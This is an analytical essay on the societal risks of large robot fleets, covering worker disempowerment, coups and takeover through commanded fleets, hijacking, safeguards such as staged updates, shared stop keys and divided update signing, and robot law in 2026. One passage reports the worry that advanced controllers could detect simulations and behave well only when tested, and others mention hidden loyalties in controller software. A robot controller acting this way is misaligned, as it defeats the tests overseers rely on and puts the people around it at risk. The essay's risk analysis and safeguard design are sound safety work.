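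Labour receives about 60% of US national income, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, so the American economy consists largely of people making things for other people. If machines did the work, that 60% would go to the machines' owners unless someone redistributed it. People might still live comfortably but have little say, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. They distinguish this from absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer secure necessities because machines and their owners outbid them for land and energy.

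AI without bodies could bring about much of this by replacing office workers, officials and advisers. Robots could also replace people who do physical work. A general strike can stop a country when people drive the lorries and run the power stations, but it could no longer do so if robots did those jobs. Police robots would also weaken open revolt as a last resort.

Workers who judge the danger of automation by their pay could feel safest shortly before they lose their bargaining power. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first, because people become more valuable in the jobs that machines can't yet do, and then collapse before automation is complete.

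People would presumably notice eventually and ask their government to share out the wealth. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this could make matters worse in one respect. A government that taxes its citizens depends on them, which gives them some power over it. They would lose some of that power if they came to depend on the government for an income funded by taxes on machines. Redistribution would still protect them from poverty, and going without it would clearly be worse, so this is a reason to secure political rights first rather than to refuse the money.

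Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, replies that such scenarios leave out the people. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, and that all the feedback in their account makes the problem worse. New technologies have provoked organised resistance, political movements and sudden reversals. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

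He adds that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, the expectation that machines will make people powerless could cause major conflict years before machines are able to make anyone powerless. That conflict might stop the process, but it could also prompt a frightened government to buy police robots sooner.

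Jedlička's criticism is partly fair, because Kulveit and colleagues give little detail about who would resist and how. But they do explain why resistance might fail. Companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and an automated police force could identify and break up protests early. The disagreement is therefore largely about timing. Even if each robot did twice as much as a person while working, as assumed earlier, ten million robots would replace only about 78 million employees, roughly one in 45 of the world's workers, so strikes and elections should still be effective. With a billion robots, resistance that began only when people felt the loss would probably come too late.

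### Do large fleets create concentrated power, or follow from it?

A large robot fleet might result from concentrated power rather than cause it. If AGI arrives before the robots, whoever controls it might take over a country using software, money and human allies, and only then order factories to build millions of robots. The number of robots would then be a poor measure of the danger, because the takeover would already have happened. Much of the remaining risk would come from workers losing their economic leverage, which other kinds of automation could also cause.

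The growth estimates make this order of events plausible, since the first ten million robots would take years to build even in a fast expansion. But a ruler who gains power through software still needs people to enforce his decisions, and they may stop cooperating. He has to worry about ambitious generals, unpaid soldiers, and guards who may not accept his heir when he dies. A robot fleet could pass to the heir and obey him as it obeyed the ruler. Robots could therefore make a takeover permanent even if they did not cause it.

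Another reply is that rival owners would restrain each other. More than 90 companies have a humanoid product, according to a McKinsey partner quoted by Gold, so no one person commands all the robots. This offers less protection than it seems to, since five makers account for about 85% of shipments. In the ten-million case, an owner who turned his 2.5 million robots against the public would still face 7.5 million from other makers. But the other companies have no legal authority to fight him, and their robots may be unarmed. They would help mainly by letting the government use their fleets.

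Competition between robot makers is a reasonable defence against an owner who tries to seize power, but a poor one against a head of government. Without owning any robots, a head of government could order every maker in the country to install the same update and arrest executives who refused. Foreign makers would be harder to coerce, but a country that relied on them would give another government similar control over its robots.

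Rivalry between states may deter one country from attacking another, at least while neither grows much faster than the other. But it also gives both a reason to automate their armies and industry quickly, and it doesn't protect citizens from their own ruler. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the worry that authoritarian governments might have an advantage in building robot industries, even if they lost the race to AGI. If they have that advantage, democracies will be under pressure to give their own leaders similar powers over the robots.

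## Choosing safeguards and testing them

A safeguard can block one route to collective harm and leave another open. For example, strong encryption keeps intruders from commanding a fleet but doesn't stop an owner with the keys from using it to do harm. Testing a safeguard on one robot also isn't enough. A robot may stop safely in a laboratory, but if its whole fleet stopped at once in a city, the robots could block every ambulance.

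### RAND's measures

Vermeer and colleagues present robot risk management as a pyramid, with safe design at the base, security in the middle and law at the top. They list example policies but give few details on how to check that each one works, and the tests below would be a start.

| Measure | Routes it helps to block | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on speed and force | Common-cause failure and hijacking, by reducing the harm each robot can do | Measure the robot's blows and grip, then try to lift the limits with an update |
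| No more ability than the task needs | All four, to some extent | Ask a hostile team to do as much harm as it can with an ordinary robot |
| Specialised controllers | Joint action, and to some extent hijacking | Give the controller work outside its job and see whether it copes |
| Updates only by cable | Hijacking by radio | Try to change the software over every wireless link |
| Safe shutdown | Common-cause failure and hijacking | Stop hundreds of robots at once in the middle of their work |
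| Keep-out zones | Common-cause failure | Send robots towards a zone while jamming or faking its signal |
| Bans on combinations of abilities | Hijacking and harmful commanders | Buy robots at random and take them apart |

Speed limits matter because the energy of a collision grows with the square of the speed. A humanoid running at the half-marathon winner's pace carries about 190 times as much energy as one walking at half a metre per second. A weak motor still limits a robot after someone rewrites the limits in its software. Vermeer and colleagues suggest restricting the grip and range of motion of robots that care for the elderly, so that they don't pinch people while lifting them. But these robots must be strong enough to lift a person, so they can still injure one. Physical limits also don't stop a robot from blocking a road.

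Under the principle of least functionality, which comes from cybersecurity, a robot should have no more ability than its task needs. A robot that only carries trays doesn't need fingers, so its maker would have to justify adding them. A small on-board computer would also restrict the models the robot can run, but makers could get round this by running the controller on a server, which would make the whole fleet depend on one network service. The principle is hardest to apply to humanoids because customers buy them for their versatility.

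Vermeer and colleagues also suggest prohibiting AGI in the controllers of mobile robots. A general AI could still help design a narrower controller in advance, but it would need a person's authorisation and supervision to build or install one. The ban would make joint action much less likely, since a controller that can only sort parcels can't plan a revolt. It would do little about shared faults, because makers copy narrow controllers as widely as general ones. It would also be hard to enforce, because there is no accepted test for where narrow AI ends and AGI begins, and makers have a strong commercial reason to make controllers as general as the ban allows. A controller that works in every home is worth more than one that only folds towels.

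Researchers have made Unitree's robots reprogram their neighbours by radio. A hijacked robot could not do this if robots accepted updates only while at rest and plugged into an authorised charging station. This rule would also prevent updates from changing a robot's behaviour halfway through a task. But if stations fetch updates from the maker's server and robots charge once a day, an intruder on that server could reach nearly the whole fleet within a day. A robot that swaps its own batteries might never plug in, and so might never receive updates. Other measures on RAND's list require radio receivers for human control and for warning signals, and an intruder could attack any of these receivers.

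For safe shutdown, Vermeer and colleagues propose that a malfunctioning robot should give first priority to avoiding people, then to avoiding critical infrastructure, and then to going somewhere safe to wait for repair. Cutting the power is a poor way to shut down a humanoid because, as ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* explains, a robot that has to keep its balance may fall over when it loses power. It therefore needs a working controller to shut down safely, but the controller may be what has failed. A second, very simple controller that can only put down a load and sit would reduce this problem, provided that updates to the main controller can't change it.

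Keep-out zones would rely on transmitters that signal robots to stay away from places such as oil refineries. They should work well against accidents, but a hijacker would instruct the robots to ignore the signal. Wiring a separate receiver directly to the motors would make that harder, but it would also let anyone with a fake transmitter keep rescue robots out of a burning building. At the most sensitive sites, such as military command centres, Vermeer and colleagues would ban robots altogether, since the labour they save there isn't worth the risk of spying or sabotage.

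The proposed bans cover combinations of abilities that are more dangerous together than apart. One would forbid the sale of armed, generally capable robots with AGI for any civilian use. Another possible ban would apply to fully automatic operations that make, assemble and deliver hazardous materials. A robot with high mobility, skilful hands and a computer able to run AGI might need a ban in some sensitive settings and careful regulation elsewhere.

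Random sampling makes it less of a problem that, as Vermeer and colleagues worry, inspectors could not keep up with so many robots. If one robot in 100 breaks a rule, inspectors who check 300 robots have a 95% chance of finding at least one that does, whether the fleet has a hundred thousand robots or a billion. If only one in 10,000 breaks it, they need to check about 30,000 for the same chance. Sampling is best at finding widespread violations, which are also the most dangerous for society. But it can't find a forbidden ability that a later update adds.

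Simulated tests would be cheaper than tests with real robots, but their results may be misleading. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a research group on the safety of AI in the physical world, expect the most advanced controllers to detect when they are in a simulation. Such controllers might behave well only in simulation. Realistic tests are expensive, and some of the most important ones, such as testing how a robot responds to a child in real danger, would be unethical.

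### Updating one robot in a hundred first

RAND's list does not include staged updates, in which a maker sends new software to a small share of its robots, watches them for a while and then updates the rest. Software companies often release updates this way. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike went out to its customers all at once and crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand.

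Suppose all the robots in the ten-million case receive their updates from one source. Updating 1% of them first exposes 100,000 robots to a bad update instead of ten million. But an urgent repair also reaches the other 9.9 million later, and an attacker can exploit the flaw in the meantime.

To compare the two dangers, let p be the chance that the update contains a serious fault that the trial would reveal, q the chance per day that someone attacks the fleet through the old flaw, and T the length of the trial in days. If a bad update and an attack would do equal harm to each robot, the trial is worthwhile when

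**p > q × T**

The number of robots doesn't affect the answer because the same 9.9 million are at risk either way. If p is one in 1,000 and q is one in 10,000, a trial of up to ten days is worthwhile. If attackers are already using the flaw and q is one in ten, the limit falls to about 15 minutes, so the maker should update every robot immediately.

A maker therefore needs a way to skip the trial in an emergency, and an intruder will try to exploit it. Someone who gets into the update system could label a malicious update as an urgent repair. Requiring a second person to approve any skipped trial would make this harder, but would delay urgent repairs by a few minutes.

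A trial also can't reveal a fault that appears only after the trial ends. Waymo's cars could have driven for months without sending a flood of requests, because the flood was caused by a large power cut. Malicious code can stay inactive until a certain date, by which time every robot has it. Staged updates are therefore poor protection against a patient attacker, though they work well against honest mistakes.

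If the maker chooses the first 100,000 robots at random from homes, hospitals and factories, the trial will reveal more than if it chooses its employees' robots, which are probably kept in better condition. No hospital should have all its robots in the first group. To check whether the trial works, the maker could secretly put a harmless fault in a trial update and see whether its engineers find it before the full release.

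### Five makers instead of one

Another way to limit the damage from one bad update is to divide the robots among several makers. Suppose one maker controls all ten million robots and has a 1% chance each year of a failure that disables its whole fleet. If five independent makers instead control two million robots each, and each has the same 1% chance, the largest single failure shrinks from ten million robots to two million, but the yearly chance of at least one failure rises from 1% to 4.9%.

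Splitting the fleet among five makers doesn't change the average number of robots disabled each year. With one maker, the average is 1% of ten million, or 100,000, and with five it is five times 1% of two million, which is also 100,000. Splitting the fleet therefore reduces expected harm only if harm grows faster than the number of robots that fail together.

Suppose harm is proportional to the number of failed robots raised to the power a. Each of the five possible failures then does (1/5)ᵃ as much harm as the failure of the whole fleet, so

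**expected harm with five makers ÷ expected harm with one = 5 × (1/5)ᵃ = 5¹⁻ᵃ**

| How harm grows | a | Expected harm with five makers, compared with one |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many robots do 1.4 times the harm | 0.5 | 2.2 times as much |
| Twice as many robots do twice the harm | 1 | The same |
| Twice as many robots do four times the harm | 2 | One-fifth |

Harm tends to grow faster than the number of failed robots when the failures overwhelm hospitals, repair crews or police. But once society has stopped functioning, further failures can't add as much harm. If emergency services could cope with up to three million failed robots, splitting the fleet among five makers would replace one possible catastrophe with several smaller emergencies that the services could manage. If they could cope with only one million, the same split would make a catastrophe almost five times as likely, although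 each catastrophe would be smaller. Keeping every possible failure within that limit would take at least ten makers.

Smaller makers might also spend less on security and fail more often. When a is 2, five makers are still better than one unless each is more than five times as likely to fail as the single large maker. The makers also have to be independent. If all five buy the same controller, a fault in it can still disable ten million robots. Regulators could test their independence by having one supplier switch off its service for a few minutes and counting how many makers' robots stop.

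### Who should be able to stop the fleet?

Being able to stop every robot at once would be very useful in a hijacking or after a bad update. Alt and colleagues note that without a network link, stopping a fleet may require people to visit warehouses, hospitals and homes, but a permanent link threatens security and privacy. Anyone who seizes the shutdown system can also stop the robots. In the billion case, a false stop command could cause a catastrophe by cutting off food and electricity.

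Sharing control of the stop command among several people can reduce the risks of both theft and unavailability. Suppose five people each hold a digital key, and any three keys can stop the fleet. If each key has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year, independently of the others, the chance that thieves get three or more is about one in 100,000, compared with 1% for a single key. If each holder has a 10% chance of being unreachable in an emergency, again independently, the chance that fewer than three can respond is just under 1%, compared with 10% for a single holder. But the advantage disappears if all five keys are kept in one company's safe, or if one storm cuts off all five holders.

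A stop command can also fail because a hijacker blocks it. To guard against this, robots could work only while they keep receiving fresh permission, perhaps once a day, and shut down safely when it expires. Blocking the signal would then stop the robots. A broken permission server would stop them too, so robots that support patients or power plants would need permission that lasts longer. Separate servers for each region would limit the damage from one false command, though police would have to send several commands to stop the entire fleet.

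Each robot could also have a physical switch that doesn't depend on the controller. Collecting ten million robots could take months, but their owners could switch most of them off within an hour if the robots didn't resist. The switch is probably the best backup for robots in homes and shops. It wouldn't work in an unstaffed warehouse, and switching off a robot that is holding a baby could injure the baby.

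The best test is a regular drill that stops some of the robots during ordinary work. It would show how many fall, how many block doors, and whether people still know how to do the robots' jobs. That knowledge becomes more important as the number of robots grows, since nobody can safely shut the robots down if essential services would collapse without them.

### Measures that bind a commander

Most of these safeguards restrain customers, intruders or careless engineers, but the owner of a fleet could lift a speed limit, approve an update or move a keep-out zone. A safeguard against the owner therefore has to be outside the owner's control. Vermeer and colleagues want an authorised controller to be able to take over any robot that malfunctions or strays towards danger, and compare this to air traffic control. That would help against accidents and intruders, but it would also create the kind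 of central command that someone planning a coup would want.

Divided authority means that no one person can direct the whole fleet. For example, each robot could reject an update unless the maker, an independent safety body and a court-appointed official had all signed it. A chip that the maker can't change remotely would check the signatures. This could stop a rogue owner, but a head of government might arrest or replace every signatory in the country. Making a foreign institution one of the signatories would prevent that, though few governments would let foreigners veto changes to their robots. An unannounced drill with a plainly unlawful command would show whether the signatories refuse to sign.

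An outside auditor can check that the robots run the controller that the maker submitted for approval. The auditor calculates a digital fingerprint of the approved software and compares it with the software in a random sample of robots. As with other inspections, 300 robots are enough to detect a substitution in 1% of the fleet. A matching fingerprint proves that the software is the same, but the approved software could still have secret loyalties. Auditors therefore also need to see the training data and records of who changed the controller.

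Legal limits on military use could preserve the need for human cooperation. A law might require one officer for every ten police or military robots. A force of 100,000 robots would then need 10,000 officers on duty at once, any of whom could refuse an order. With reliable robots and no such law, one person can look after 800 robots, so 125 people would be enough. The law would require much of the labour that the robots were meant to save, which makes it hard to keep during an arms race. A ruler who controls the courts could also ignore it, so it works best if the robots' hardware also requires an officer's approval.

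There is little research on this kind of safeguard, and two of the most relevant policy papers largely leave out the robots whose commanders could do the most harm. Perlo and colleagues restrict their analysis mainly to civilian robots, although they say military and police robots also need urgent attention. RAND's analysis leaves out the robots that states build for war.

### The law in December 2026

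#### European Union

The EU's Machinery Regulation, passed in 2023, covers many kinds of robots and was due to replace older rules in January 2027. It deals with physical hazards such as unsafe materials and missing emergency stops. According to Perlo and colleagues, it also bars machines from acting beyond their "defined task and movement space". That rule suits an industrial arm but is hard to apply to a household humanoid whose task is whatever its owner asks for.

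The EU's separate AI Act would have imposed further duties on many AI systems in machines. Perlo and colleagues criticised the overlap between the two laws in 2025. For instance, one required makers to keep data on safety-related decisions for a year, while the other required at least six months. The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, has since amended both laws. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that machinery makers no longer have to meet the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems directly.

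The European Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. According to a Northern Ireland Assembly summary, these include risk management, data governance, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* objects that, until then, no equivalent legal duties will cover AI that performs safety functions in machines, such as emergency braking. Makers can follow the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but these can't replace the missing legal duties.

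That criticism is fair, but moving machinery out of the AI Act is only part of the cause. According to *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (Caroli, 2026), the same reform gave AI systems in other regulated products until 2 August 2028 to comply. If the Commission copies the Act's duties into the machinery rules faithfully and on time, machines will be regulated no later and no less strictly than those products. The greater danger is that the new machinery rules will be late or weak. Industry supported the move, arguing that two sets of rules would duplicate work and raise costs.

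The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 covers connected products in general. Since September 2026, makers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. From December 2027, they will also have to design products securely and supply security updates. The act is the EU law most directly relevant to mass hijacking, and it would probably shorten the long delays before some makers fix security flaws in their robots.

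#### United States

American measures mostly concern where robots come from. In July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC, 2026) added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that threatens national security. The term covers mobile robots such as humanoids and robot dogs. CBS News' *Humanoid robot imports banned as U.S. targets Chinese products* (2026) calls the decision an import ban on new foreign-made models. The ban names no country, but lawyers widely understand it to target China, according to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*. Makers can apply for conditional approval (Morgan Lewis, *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List*, 2026).

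Robots that already have authorisation can stay in use. Security Affairs' *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks* quotes the FCC as saying that they may receive software updates until at least 1 January 2029. This is sensible, because robots without updates would keep their known flaws. But a foreign maker could send a malicious update through the same channel. Because the ban covers only new models, it does not remove that danger and may not stop the number of foreign robots from growing.

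Other proposals would restrict which robots the government can use. Reuters' *Lawmakers Push Bill to Ban Government Use of Chinese Robots* (2026) describes a bill that would stop federal agencies from buying or operating ground robots from China and other adversaries. The military and police could still study such robots if they couldn't exchange data with China. In July, the House of Representatives passed a defence bill with a similar ban for the armed forces. The ban covers buying, leasing and operating humanoids but not civilian sales, according to VietTimes' *Hạ viện Mỹ thông qua dự luật cấm quân đội sử dụng*.

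These measures could reduce the risk that a foreign government takes control of robots in American homes and factories, but they do nothing about faults, intruders or harmful commanders in American fleets. The import ban may increase those risks. It shuts out new models from the five largest makers, so most new robots in the United States might eventually come from two or three companies. And if American factories come to supply all the country's robots, a president who misused them would no longer depend on deliveries from China.

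#### China and international standards

China's first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027. One of the drafters, interviewed in Beijing Daily (2026), described them as mostly minimum levels of performance. For example, a robot should pick up rigid objects with one arm at least 90% of the time and reach a stable walking speed of at least one metre per second. The standards also recommend a top speed of half a metre per second near people. That limits injuries, but most of the requirements are meant to make robots comparable and useful rather than to contain a fleet.

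A later set of standards may do more. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports on a ministry draft that calls for at least 100 standards by 2028. They would include a grading system for robots' abilities, social-impact assessments and a unique identifier for each robot. The identifiers and grades could give inspectors much of the information they need to calculate an effective number. Their usefulness will depend on who can see the register, and a government could also use it to find every robot it might want to command.

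International standards cover industrial robots and service robots, but humanoids fall between the two categories. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is therefore preparing a standard for industrial mobile robots that must balance to stay upright. ZDNet Korea reports that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it and aim to publish it around May 2028. Robots may leave their safety cages before the standard is published. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) expects this to happen by about April 2028. ISO standards are voluntary, although customers and regulators can require them.

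### What the rules leave out

Perlo and colleagues compared the risks of embodied AI with American, British and EU policies for ordinary robots, self-driving cars and AI agents without bodies. In all three areas, they found at least partial coverage of physical harm but a significant lack of rules on job losses, inequality and the concentration of power. The changes in 2026 have not altered this, since the new laws and standards contain little about who may command a fleet.

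They also identify gaps in the rules for physical safety. Consumer laboratories can test a robot's materials and locks, but they can't be expected to judge a controller that works in homes, schools and streets. Few reliable tests of such controllers exist. It is also unclear who should monitor robots after sale, or how the EU's requirement that people can always "correct" a machine applies to a robot that acts by itself. Correction could mean taking control of the robot immediately or sending it new software later, and these carry very different risks of hijacking.

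Perlo and colleagues propose mandatory certification before robots enter public use. Each model would come with a description of its training, safety measures and intended settings, and a government could forbid its use anywhere else. They also want robots to carry a recorder, like an aircraft's black box, that preserves what the robot sensed before an accident. Both ideas are useful, but they focus on individual models and incidents. A robot that is safe on its own could be certified even if it becomes dangerous when two million copies are waiting for help from the same server.

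The law may also be unclear about who must pay if one company puts new AI into another company's old robot and it injures someone. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 offers a model, since it makes an authorised company responsible for a car while the car drives itself. Clear liability would encourage makers to prevent ordinary accidents, but it would be a much weaker incentive to prevent society-level harm, because a company can't pay more than it owns. For a firm worth $10 billion, a disaster that costs $1 trillion is financially no worse than one that costs $10 billion.

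None of these laws or standards limits how many robots one update may reach, requires makers to release updates in stages, or divides control of a shutdown command. The closest precedent Perlo and colleagues mention is in China, where officials have announced rules for remote updates to self-driving cars because an update can hide a defect or introduce a new one. Research also tends to focus on single machines. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies of humanoid safety and found that most were about physical safety, while fewer dealt with cybersecurity or standards.

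### What restrictions cost

The abilities that make a robot dangerous usually also make it useful. Suppose a robot spends a third of its working time walking among people, and a rule cuts its walking speed from 1 to 0.5 metres per second. Each job then takes a third longer, so the robot does a quarter less work. If the rule applied to every robot in the ten-million case, the loss would be four million of the 16 million person-equivalents, or the work of nearly 20 million full-time employees. Some of that work would be care for the sick and elderly, so the loss would not be purely financial.

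Vermeer and colleagues doubt that any comprehensive restriction on combinations of abilities can avoid such costs, and conclude that few, if any, "no regrets" options would leave a country's economic competitiveness intact. A country that restricts its own makers might also end up buying robots from a rival with looser rules. They therefore want most restrictions to depend on the setting, and would ban only the most dangerous combinations across all civilian settings. They also want a permanent institution to weigh the risks against the benefits.

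Their doubt applies less to safeguards that limit what one command can do to a fleet, because staged updates, shared keys and random inspections leave a robot as fast, strong and skilful as before. These safeguards still cost money and cause delays, so the only maker to adopt them may lose customers to one that releases new abilities sooner. A rule that applied to every maker in a market would remove most of that disadvantage.

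Safeguards that need new hardware are much cheaper to introduce early. If an independent stop circuit added $50 to the cost of a new robot, fitting one to as many robots as exist today would cost $2.5 million. If makers waited until there were ten million robots without the circuit, and each needed a $200 visit from a technician to add it, the visits alone would cost $2 billion.
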